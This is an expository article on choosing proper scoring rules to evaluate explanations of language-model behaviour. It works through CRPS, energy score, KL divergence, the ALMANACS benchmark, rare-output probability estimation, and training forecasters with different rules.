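The loss ln v + (y − m)²/v scores a forecast with mean m and variance v against the outcome y. Apart from a constant and a factor of 2, it is the log loss of a normal forecast, but forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the mean and variance of their belief even if that belief isn't normal. For a belief with mean M and variance V, the expected loss is ln v + (V + (M − m)²)/v. The best m is M, and the slope in v is then 1/v − V/v², which is zero only at v = V. Like any rule that scores only a summary, this loss can't distinguish between beliefs that share the summary, in this case the mean and variance.

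### Outputs that are often exactly zero

A density can't describe a belief about a sparse feature, because much of the probability is on exactly zero. The spike trick would also work very well at zero. The evaluator has two reasonable options.

One way to handle activations that can be exactly zero is to ask separately for the probability π that the activation is zero and for a density g over its size if it isn't. The log loss is then −ln π if the activation is zero and −ln(1 − π) − ln g(y) if it is a nonzero value y. Suppose a reader gives the activation on a place name a 0.6 chance of being zero and otherwise expects a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Their loss is 0.51 if the activation is zero and 0.92 + 2.11 = 3.03 if it is 12.

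Scoring g only on words where the feature is active gives the reader no incentive to exaggerate, because g is a forecast for those words only. The evaluator can therefore use a different proper loss for each answer, such as the Brier score for π and CRPS for g. Separate scores also show whether an explanation helps the reader predict when the feature is active, how strongly it responds, or both.

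The other option is to apply CRPS to the whole forecast, including the probability placed on exactly zero. In the earlier example, place names make up a tenth of the text, and the feature has an activation of 10 on 40 per cent of them, which is 4 per cent of all words. The table compares readers who report medians with readers who report full forecasts.

| Explanation | Full forecast | Mean absolute error of the median | Mean CRPS |
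|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 per cent chance of a 10 on every word | 0.40 | 0.384 |
| "Never active" | Certain of 0 on every word | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| "Place names" | 40 per cent chance of a 10 on place names, certain of 0 elsewhere | 0.40 | 0.240 |

Unlike absolute error, CRPS separates the three. It puts the place-name explanation well ahead, and puts "never active" behind no explanation at all, since it denies a 4 per cent chance that is real. (Many researchers score predicted activations by their correlation with the real ones, which is a different test with flaws of its own.)

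A single CRPS doesn't show where a forecast went wrong. If the reader with the place-name explanation thought active words had an activation of 12 instead of 10, their mean CRPS would rise from 0.240 to 0.272. Misjudging how often the feature is active could raise it by the same amount.

### Several numbers at once

An evaluator may want a forecast of several outputs together, such as the activations of two features on the same word. The energy score extends CRPS to this case by replacing the distance between numbers with the straight-line distance between vectors:

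E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖

The energy score is strictly proper for beliefs with a finite average distance from zero. Gneiting and Raftery show that this remains true if the evaluator raises each distance to a power β between 0 and 2. At β = 2, however, the score depends only on the squared distance between the forecast's mean and the outcome.

Adding up a separate CRPS for each number is also proper, but it misses any connection between them. Suppose two features are either both at 0 or both at 10, with equal probability. One reader knows this, and another thinks each feature is equally likely to be at 0 or 10, independently of the other. Both readers give the same forecast for each feature, so both have a summed CRPS of 5. The energy score, where lower is better, is 3.54 for the reader who knows about the connection and 4.27 for the other.

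The energy score needs only samples from a forecast, so it is practical when nobody can compute the forecast's density. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a language model that predicts four tokens at a time, with each group compressed into a vector of 128 numbers. The model can generate these vectors but can't calculate how probable they are, so it couldn't be trained with log loss. An evaluator could also use the energy score to score a reader who can only give examples of what they expect.

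The evaluator should choose the scale of each number in advance, because numbers with large values otherwise dominate the distance. For logits, it is better to score the differences between them than the logits themselves, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### Sorting numbers into bins

The evaluator can also divide the range into bins, ask for the probability of each, and score the forecast with a classification loss. This is easier for human readers and works even when a model repeats exact values. The probability of a bin can't exceed 1, so a forecaster gains nothing by narrowing a spike inside it. For a sparse feature, the evaluator can give exact zeros their own bin and divide the positive activations into a few more.

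Binning a continuous output discards differences within a bin and exaggerates small differences across an edge. Suppose the bins are "5 or below" and "above 5", and the output is 5.1. A reader who was certain of 4.9 gets the worst possible score, while one who was certain of 10 gets a perfect score. With more bins, the ranked probability score reduces this problem because it penalises a forecast less for being one bin away than for being several bins away. If the bins differ in width, the evaluator should weight the term for each threshold by the distance to the next threshold, so that the score approximates CRPS.

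The log loss depends on the number of bins. A narrow bin of width w has a probability of about p(y) × w, so its log loss is about −ln p(y) − ln w, and halving the width of every bin adds about 0.69 nats. Log losses from tests with different bins are therefore not comparable. Choosing the edges after seeing the readers' forecasts would let a researcher favour one explanation over another. The best edges are usually those that matter to the people who use the model. If staff review every message with a risk score above 7, an edge at 7 tests whether the explanation helps them predict which messages they will have to review.

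## What changes when the model's own probabilities can be read?

An evaluator who runs a language model themselves can often read the probabilities from which the model samples its answers. If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.9, the evaluator can compare the reader's forecast with 0.9 without sampling an answer.

### Splitting the expected loss

Write p for the model's probability of Yes and r for the probability that the reader reports. The answer will be Yes with probability p, so the expected log loss is

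−p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r)

The evaluator knows both numbers and can calculate this exactly. As in the proof that log loss is strictly proper, it splits into two parts:

entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

KL divergence = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

The entropy depends only on the model, so no explanation can remove it. The squared error of the reported probability splits in a similar way:

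p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The Brier score is twice this. With more than two classes, the expected Brier score is the sum of p(k)(1 − p(k)) over the classes, which the reader cannot reduce, plus the squared distance between the reader's probabilities and the model's.

Suppose the model's probability p is 0.9 and the reader reports 0.7. The expected log loss is 0.441, of which 0.325 is entropy and 0.116 is divergence. The expected squared error is 0.13, of which 0.09 is irreducible. Even a perfect explanation could not lower the expected log loss below 0.325.

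Subtracting the irreducible part of the score leaves the ranking of readers unchanged. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, suggest that people may prefer the divergence to the raw score because its ideal value is zero. The subtraction also makes tests on different models easier to compare, because without it a model whose answers are close to coin tosses would look harder to explain than it is.

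### Why this removes sampling noise

Suppose a second reader reports 0.8 for the same question. This is closer to the model's probability of 0.9 than the first reader's 0.7, and the expected log loss is 0.362 instead of 0.441. But if the evaluator scores one sampled answer, there is a one in ten chance that the answer is No and the first reader gets the better score. An evaluator who reads the model's probability always ranks the two readers correctly.

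In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates how much reading a language model's probabilities helps when measuring its accuracy. The variance of an average score has two sources, the choice of questions and the randomness of the answer to each question. Reading the probabilities removes the second source. In his example, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and reading it cuts the variance by two thirds compared with grading one answer per question. Sampling six answers per question cuts it by five ninths. The variance of a reader's average loss has the same two sources, though the size of the reduction will differ. Only more test questions can reduce the remaining variance.

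An evaluator might also try to remove the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random sampled answers are. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour. Lowering the temperature can also increase the variance between questions. In one of his examples, setting it to zero turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0, which triples that variance.

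If the evaluator can't read the probabilities, they can run the model several times and compare the forecast with the share of Yes answers. Thorarinsdottir and her co-authors show that a divergence derived from a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty on average, however few the runs. Many other distances do not. Suppose the model says Yes with probability 0.9 and the evaluator runs it three times. All three answers will be Yes 73 per cent of the time. If the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the share of Yes answers, a reader who knows the true probability expects a loss of 0.146 from forecasting 0.9 but only 0.1 from forecasting 1. This incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of runs grows, and it disappears if the evaluator can read the probability exactly.

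### The reader's uncertainty about the probability

Reading p removes the randomness from the target, but the reader still doesn't know what p is when making a prediction. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a model nearly always says Yes to requests from staff and almost never to requests from strangers. The reader can't tell who wrote the new request, so they think p is 0.05 with probability 0.6 and 0.9 with probability 0.4.

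The target is now a number the reader is uncertain about, so the earlier results about means and medians apply to it. The mean of the reader's belief about p is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.39, and the median is 0.05.

| Report | Expected log loss | Expected KL divergence | Expected squared error, (r − p)² | Expected absolute error, \|r − p\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.950 | 0.289 | 0.34 |
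| 0.39 | 0.669 | 0.420 | 0.173 | 0.408 |

Log loss rewards the mean because, for a fixed report r, it is a straight line in p. Averaging it over the reader's possible values of p therefore gives the same result as putting their mean, 0.39, into the formula. The reader does best by reporting 0.39, just as if they knew that to be the probability of a Yes. Subtracting the entropy doesn't change the best report, so KL divergence rewards the mean too. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) confirms the link with the earlier results for point predictions by listing KL divergence and squared distance as members of the Bregman family, whose losses all reward the mean.

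*Proper local scoring rules* notes that the expected score is always linear in the true probabilities, so the same argument works for every proper scoring rule and any number of classes. The reader's best report is the average of the distributions they think the model might have.

The honest reader's expected log loss of 0.669 is the sum of the model's average entropy, 0.249, and the 0.420 that comes from not knowing whether p is 0.05 or 0.9. An explanation that helped the reader recognise requests from staff could remove the 0.420.

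Absolute error rewards reporting the median, as Gneiting found for point predictions generally. The median here is 0.05, which doesn't reflect the 40 per cent chance that the model is likely to say Yes. If the evaluator instead applied absolute error to one sampled answer, the best report would be 0. Under log loss, the best report is 0.39 whether the evaluator reads p or samples an answer.

The total variation distance extends absolute error to more than two classes. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast and the model's probabilities, and for two classes it equals |r − p|. With three or more classes, it can fail to reward one report over another. Suppose the reader knows that a model always gives the same one of three answers, but thinks each is equally likely to be that answer. The distance from a forecast to the model's distribution is one minus the probability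 the forecast gave to that answer. The expected distance is two thirds for every forecast, so the reader gains nothing by reporting one third for each answer.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. Log loss leads to the version with the true distribution first, and *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) lists it that way. Thorarinsdottir and her co-authors print the version with the forecast first, which rewards a different report. In the example, this second version is lowest at a report of 0.29, found by averaging the log-odds of 0.05 and 0.9 instead of the probabilities.

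A single reported probability can't show how unsure the reader is about p. A reader who was certain that p is 0.39 would give the same report as the one who can't tell staff from strangers. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, considered asking forecasters for a distribution over possible values of p. They concluded that no meaningful loss calculated from sampled outcomes rewards an honest answer. With one sampled answer per question, this is because both readers expect a Yes with probability 0.39. Any given report therefore has the same expected loss for both, so no loss can make a different report uniquely best for each.

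An evaluator who can read p avoids this problem because p is then an ordinary numerical target. The reader can report 0.05 with probability 0.6 and 0.9 with probability 0.4, and the evaluator can score this forecast with CRPS. The honest forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.204, compared with 0.408 for claiming to be certain that p is 0.39.

### ALMANACS

The ALMANACS benchmark (Mills and colleagues, 2023) scores explanations against probabilities read directly from the model. It covers two small language models, flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl and vicuna-7b-v1.3, and twelve topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions, power seeking and sycophancy. All the questions are yes/no and have no agreed answer, because otherwise a reader could predict a competent model's answers just by knowing the subject.

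Each topic has 15 templates, which are short scenarios with five blanks and 15 possible phrases for each blank. In one, a doctor must choose between saving a group of patients and saving a single patient, and the phrases change who the patients are. Each template produces 500 training questions and 50 test questions. The training questions use only some of the phrases, so the test questions contain phrases and combinations that the reader has never seen. Mills and colleagues selected the templates on which logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted the model worst.

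An "explainer" adds an explanation to each training question. The reader, GPT-4, then sees a test question and the ten most similar training questions, each with its explanation and the model's probability of Yes. It gets no explanation of the test question, so it can't copy the answer from one. GPT-4 is prompted to give a single probability.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation:

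- a counterfactual, which is a similar question to which the model gave a clearly different probability
- a rationalisation, in which the model explains its own answer in words
- a list of the 25 words or word fragments with the highest attention weights inside the model
- a similar list from Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output

As a control, GPT-4 also made predictions from the ten questions and probabilities alone. The table gives mean scores over the twelve topics, with flan-alpaca first and vicuna second. Lower is better for the two distances, and higher is better for Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the model's probabilities.

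| Method | KL divergence | Total variation | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the training average | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.21 / 0.22 | 0.33 / 0.32 |
| Copy the most similar training question | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.43 / 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.64 / 0.72 |
| GPT-4, no explanation | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.66 / 0.77 |
| GPT-4, counterfactuals | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.79 |
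| GPT-4, rationalisations | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.67 / 0.77 |
| GPT-4, attention | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.76 |
| GPT-4, Integrated Gradients | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.75 |

Mills and colleagues concluded that no method reliably improved on the control. The clearest success was on sycophancy, where counterfactuals lowered the KL divergence for flan-alpaca from 0.19 to 0.15. (Some studies from 2026 found more benefit from models' explanations of themselves.)

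A null result like this could mean that GPT-4 can't use explanations at all. To check, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula and gave GPT-4 explanations they knew were accurate. A rough description of the formula lowered the KL divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights lowered it to 0.16. GPT-4 still made mistakes even then. In one printed example, it correctly set out the last step of the calculation, for a total of −1.24, but answered 0.775 instead of 0.22. Mills and colleagues also had ten people make predictions on a sample of the original questions, and again no kind of explanation clearly beat the control overall.

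They describe KL divergence as a proper scoring rule and total variation as not proper, and include the latter because it is easier to understand and never exceeds 1. The derivation above supports this classification, although a reader who knows p exactly does best by reporting it under either measure. When the reader is unsure of p, the best report is the mean of their beliefs about p under KL divergence and the median under total variation. GPT-4's instructions asked for its "best estimate", which could mean either the mean or the median. Spearman's correlation doesn't test the level of the predictions, since halving every one of them would leave it unchanged.

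The choice of measure affected some comparisons. For flan-alpaca, always predicting the average beat copying the most similar question on KL divergence, 0.15 to 0.21, but lost narrowly on total variation, 0.21 to 0.20. The average is a cautious prediction, while a copied probability may be close to 0 or 1 and badly wrong. For vicuna on the topic of situational awareness, rationalisations raised KL divergence from 0.12 to 0.27 but left total variation at 0.12, probably because GPT-4 made a few very confident mistakes. The four methods still produced no consistent gain on any of the three measures.

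### Do these probabilities match the written answer?

The probabilities in ALMANACS are for the first token of the answer. Mills and colleagues added up the probabilities of tokens such as "Yes" and "yes", then divided by the total for all Yes-like and No-like tokens. This works if the model nearly always begins with one of these tokens. But if the model gives 0.06 to Yes, 0.02 to No and 0.92 to other openings, such as the start of a refusal, the calculation gives Yes a probability of 0.75, although the model rarely begins with either word. Evaluators should therefore also report the total probability of the Yes-like and No-like tokens, as Mills and colleagues did.

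*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its written answer. On opinion questions, the two differed 66.2 per cent of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.3 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals and conversational openings such as "Sure" caused part of the mismatch. On a test of factual knowledge, the rates were 51.4 and 13.2 per cent. These models are now old, but an evaluator can easily repeat the check on a sample of questions.

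Newer models can still give very different probabilities depending on how the evaluator obtains them. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities of Yes should add up to 1. With first-token probabilities, the sum differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model favoured No for both questions. When the model stated its probabilities in writing, the average difference was 0.122.

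These inconsistencies would be a serious problem for someone trying to learn what the model believes, but they matter less for testing an explanation of its behaviour. If the model answers No to both questions, a good explanation should help the reader predict that. But the evaluator has to choose the probability that corresponds to how people use the model, and tell the reader to predict that one.

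Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token doesn't indicate the conclusion. The evaluator can't read the probability of Yes directly, because it is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. Miller recommends sampling several complete answers in such cases. The evaluator can also read the probability of Yes at the end of each sampled piece of reasoning and average the results, as long as the reader makes their forecast without seeing the reasoning.

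The average is only an estimate of p, so the choice of loss matters again. Suppose that in 70 per cent of cases the model's reasoning ends with a 0.99 probability of Yes, and in the rest with 0.01, so p is about 0.70. If the evaluator samples the reasoning once, a reader who knows these figures does best by reporting about 0.70 under log loss or squared error, but 0.99 under absolute error.

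## If several losses all reward honesty, does the choice matter?

The choice matters because two strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts in opposite orders. Every such rule gives the best expected score to the model's true probabilities, but no explanation lets a reader work those out exactly, so in practice evaluators compare forecasts that are all somewhat wrong.

Suppose a model answers Yes to all ten inputs in a test. Reader A gives Yes a probability of 0.99 on nine inputs and 0.01 on the tenth. Reader B gives it 0.65 every time. A may have read an explanation that stated a precise rule but wrongly listed an exception, and B may have read a vague remark that the model usually agrees.

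| Reader | Mean Brier score | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| B | 0.123 | 0.431 |

A has the better Brier score, calculated here as the squared error of the probability of Yes, and B has the better log loss. Both rules reward honesty, but they differ in how heavily they penalise one large mistake compared with many small ones.

### Adding up errors across decision thresholds

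Suppose staff use a reader's forecasts to decide whether to warn customers that a spam filter will probably flag their messages, and they send a warning if the reported probability is above a threshold t. Let the loss be t for a needless warning and 1 − t for a missed one. If the true probability of a flag is q, the expected loss is (1 − q) × t from warning and q × (1 − t) from staying silent, so warning is better exactly when q is above t. A threshold of 0.1 suits staff who think a missed warning is nine times as bad as a needless one.

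For any fixed t, this cost is a proper scoring rule, because a reader who reports q leads the staff to the cheaper action. It isn't strictly proper, since every report on the same side of t has the same cost. To get a strictly proper rule, we can add up the costs over all thresholds, giving each threshold a positive weight w(t). For a reported probability r, the loss is then

S(r, 1) = the integral from r to 1 of (1 − t) × w(t) dt, if the output is Yes

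S(r, 0) = the integral from 0 to r of t × w(t) dt, if the output is No

Mark Schervish described this construction in 1989. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, state the general result that every proper scoring rule for yes/no outcomes is a mixture of such threshold costs, specified by the rule's weight function. Choosing a proper rule therefore means deciding which thresholds matter.

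A constant weight of 2 gives squared error, because the integrals are (1 − r)² and r². A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives log loss. This weight is about 25 times as large at a threshold of 0.01 as at 0.5, so log loss depends much more than squared error on how accurate a forecast is when the outcome is nearly certain. Zero-one loss puts all its weight on the threshold 0.5. On the graph of a rule's generalised entropy, the weight at t is how sharply the curve bends there, so the curve for zero-one loss is straight except for a corner at 0.5.

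The weights explain the reversal between A and B. The two readers lead to the same decisions at thresholds below 0.01 or above 0.99, so only the thresholds in between can make their scores differ.

| Thresholds | A's misses | B's misses | Effect on total Brier score | Effect on total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.65 | 1 | 0 | 0.858 in B's favour | 4.17 in B's favour |
| 0.65 to 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1.102 in A's favour | 3.79 in A's favour |

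Someone who acts at a threshold of 0.3 should prefer B, and someone who acts at 0.8 should prefer A. An evaluator who knows the threshold can score the decisions at that threshold. One who doesn't can plot each reader's total loss against the threshold t. If one reader's curve is never above the other's, that reader does at least as well under every proper rule. If the curves cross, as they do here, A will score better under some proper rules and B under others.

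Proper rules can rank two explanations differently even if both readers' forecasts match the model's actual frequencies. Suppose a model says Yes to half of all requests. The first explanation lets a reader be certain of the answer to a fifth of the requests, half of them Yes and half No, but gives no useful information about the rest. The second divides all requests into two equal groups, and the model says Yes to 75 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other. The expected Brier score is 0.200 with the first explanation and 0.188 with the second, while the expected log loss is 0.555 with the first and 0.562 with the second. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score favours the second explanation and log loss favours the first. Log loss penalises misplaced confidence heavily, but it also gives more credit for justified certainty, so it is not simply the more cautious choice.

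### Rare outputs

The choice of weights matters most when the outputs are very rare. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to predict how often particular tokens would be the top choice of three small language models on random inputs. They made a separate estimate for each of eight kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. They picked tokens whose true shares lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 runs, so these tokens would almost never appear by chance. In this kind of test, the estimate is itself the explanation, so the reader only has to repeat it.

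Squared error is nearly useless for such small numbers. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the estimate is 100,000 times too low, but the squared error is only about 10⁻¹⁰. KL divergence has a milder version of the same problem. When the true probability p and the estimate r are both small, it is roughly

p × (r/p − ln(r/p) − 1)

Because of the factor p at the front, the same relative error adds 1,000 times as much to the loss at p = 10⁻⁵ as at p = 10⁻⁸. An average over many tokens would therefore mainly reflect the most common ones.

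Wu and Hilton instead chose the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/r − ln(p/r) − 1

which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. It rewards reporting the mean, because it is the Bregman loss for φ(y) = −ln y.

This loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates. It is 6.70 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.40 for one ten times too high. For a factor of 1,000, the losses are 992 and 5.91. This asymmetry suits someone who worries about missing a dangerous output, but a few severe underestimates can dominate the average.

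Squared error in log space, (ln p − ln r)², isn't proper, although it also depends only on the ratio of p to r and treats a tenfold error the same in both directions. Squared error rewards reporting the mean of the quantity it is applied to, which here is ln p rather than p. Suppose a reader thinks a harmful output has a probability of either 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸, with equal chances of each. The best report under this loss is 10⁻⁶, halfway between them on the log scale, but the reader's mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times higher. Over a million uses of the model, the reader should expect about 50 harmful outputs, but a report of 10⁻⁶ implies one. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the same reader has an expected loss of 3.91 for reporting the mean and 49.0 for reporting 10⁻⁶.

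Squared error in log space would be a reasonable loss if the evaluator explicitly asked for the average order of magnitude. But multiplying that answer by the number of uses would be a mistake, because it treats the answer as a probability.

Wu and Hilton know that squared error in log space is improper and report it only as a check. They mainly compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the rare output and corrects for the search, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. They also included the best single guess for all tokens. For each of the three models, the average losses ranked the five approaches in the same order under both measures, with importance sampling ahead. An improper loss can still rank methods sensibly when none was designed to exploit it, but the evaluator can't count on that.

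### When the estimate is zero

Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the output, so its estimate is zero, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by replacing each method's estimate x with a × xᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and kind of input, and tested each token with a formula fitted to the other tokens.

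Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this correction needs the true probabilities of other rare tokens, which nobody would have in real use. The resulting score describes a method plus a repair that its users couldn't make. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero, the shifted-power loss:

the integral from p to r of (t − p) ÷ (t + ε)^α dt

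It comes from the threshold construction, with the weight function 1 ÷ (t + ε)^α. Only thresholds between the true probability and the estimate contribute, because at every other threshold the estimate leads to the right decision. The evaluator sets three numbers:

- α controls how quickly the weight grows near zero, and so how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate by the same factor.
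- ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.
- γ, the "rarity premium", gives extra weight to the rarest outputs in the average over all outputs.

Parulekar and Liu weight each output's loss by p^(α − 2 − γ) when they take the average. When γ is 0 and ε is very small, the result depends almost entirely on the ratio between the estimate and the truth. The table shows this weighted loss for a tenfold error, with ε set to 0.

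| α | Closest familiar loss | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error | 0.405 | 40.5 |
| 1 | Log loss, for small probabilities | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | None | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 6.70 | 1.40 |

For a rare output, log loss penalises a tenfold overestimate of the probability nearly five times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate. Log loss is nonetheless known for punishing underestimates, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero.

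The penalty for estimating a probability of zero depends mostly on ε. With α = 2 and ε = 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, one of the settings Parulekar and Liu use, estimating zero for an output with a true probability of 10⁻⁶ gives a loss of about 3 million. Making ε ten times larger cuts this to about 300,000. An evaluator who clips probabilities for log loss has to make the same choice. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude and found that their main comparisons held over nearly the whole range, but the losses of the methods that often return zero changed sharply.

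Parulekar and Liu compared four methods on Wu and Hilton's data. Two were versions of importance sampling, ITGIS and MHIS. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's internal activity into two components and recombines components from different inputs as if they were independent. Their own method, GA-AMLS, works in stages. It keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, alters the copies slightly, and repeats until some states produce the token. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each stage. The table gives average losses for the models with one, two and four layers.

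| Method | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| QLD | 67.3 / 53.7 / 47.0 | 7.87 / 2,017 / 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 / 50.8 / 27.6 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

With equal penalties for underestimates and overestimates (α = 1.5), GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With heavier penalties for underestimates (α = 2), QLD did best on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, which is penalized only lightly when α is 2. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but some of its estimates are far too low.

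Importance sampling, which did best in Wu and Hilton's tests, came last in both columns, probably mainly because Parulekar and Liu scored the zeros without a fitted correction. They also fixed a bug in the QLD code that had worsened QLD's results. The loss at α = 2 is almost the same as the one Wu and Hilton used, so in this case the treatment of zeros mattered more than the formula.

Some of the true probabilities are also estimated imprecisely. An output with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency has a relative standard error of about 48 per cent. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the outputs with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. The models are all tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the methods would behave the same way on large ones.

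### A hidden cost of weighting by the true probability

If a reader knows p exactly, reporting it minimises the shifted-power loss at any setting. If the reader is unsure of p, reporting its mean minimises the expected loss for any α, provided the loss omits the extra factor p^(α − 2 − γ). The evaluator can therefore penalise underestimates more heavily without giving readers a reason to exaggerate. The pinball loss lacks this property, because changing its penalties changes the best report.

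The factor p^(α − 2 − γ) spoils this. Parulekar and Liu argue that it does no harm because it doesn't depend on the estimate. That is true for a reader who knows p, but an unsure reader does best by reweighting their belief in the same way, as Gneiting's result on weighted losses implies. Writing W for p^(α − 2 − γ), the best report becomes

(the mean of W × p) ÷ (the mean of W)

For the reader who thinks 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ equally likely, the results are:

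| Setting | Best report |
|---|---|
| α = 2, γ = 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| α = 1.5, γ = 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| α = 2, γ = 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| α = 4, γ = 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The symmetric setting, α = 1.5, thus rewards exactly the same report as squared error in log space. Parulekar and Liu use α = 2 and γ = 1 for stress tests of the rarest outputs, to focus attention on rare failures. This setting is worse, because it rewards an unsure reader for reporting a probability 2,500 times lower than their mean. The weighted loss rewards reporting the mean only if α = 2 + γ, which makes W always 1. Their setting for audits of catastrophic risks, in the last row of the table, meets this condition.

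No choice of loss removes this conflict entirely. If a loss rewards the mean and depends only on the ratio of p to r, its weight function must be proportional to 1/t², which gives the Itakura–Saito loss and its fixed asymmetry. An evaluator who wants equal penalties in both directions has to give up either the reward for honest means or equal treatment of common and rare outputs. An evaluator who only wants to emphasise certain outputs can choose the weights from information the reader also has, such as how harmful each output would be.

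### Training a forecaster with different proper rules

A proper rule can also serve as a reward for training a language model to forecast. The choice of rule might matter more here, because training stops long before the model reaches the best possible forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B in five separate runs, each with a different strictly proper rule. The questions were about events in the news, such as whether a candidate would win an election. The model saw only articles published before a cutoff date and had to give a probability of Yes.

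Three of the rules were log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score. Turtel and colleagues built the other two directly from weight functions. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on thresholds around 0.1 to 0.2, and Beta(8,8) puts most weight around 0.5. The model wrote eight answers to each training question, and training made answers with better-than-average scores more likely. Every run used the same model, the same 7,076 training questions, the same number of training steps and the same other settings.

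They then tested the results on 965 other questions, with five forecasts per question. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. AUC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Higher is better for AUC, and lower is better for the other columns.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | AUC |
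|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical score | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

Training with any of the five rules lowered the Brier score, and most of the differences between rules were much smaller than that improvement. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and the one trained on log loss had the best log loss, but this pattern did not hold when Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of those two rules, using different random seeds. The models trained on log loss then had slightly better averages on both measures, with a mean Brier score of 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the average AUC was identical. Scores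 for the three models trained on the Brier rule ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between the two averages.

Some differences did hold up. The models trained on log loss had a lower average calibration error across the three seeds, 0.043 against 0.066 for Brier training. According to a statistical model of the forecasts, those from Brier training contained more information about which events would happen, while those from log-loss training had less random variation. Random variation matters less to someone who plans to average many forecasts, because averaging removes much of it.

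Beta(8,8) came last among the trained models on three of the four measures and improved log loss only slightly over no training. This is probably because less than 0.01 per cent of its weight lies below a threshold of 0.1, so a model whose actual estimate is 0.02 can report 0.1 with almost no increase in expected loss. Only 28.5 per cent of the test events happened, and many of the test events presumably looked unlikely in advance. Although Beta(8,8) is strictly proper, it gives a model almost no incentive to be accurate about such events.

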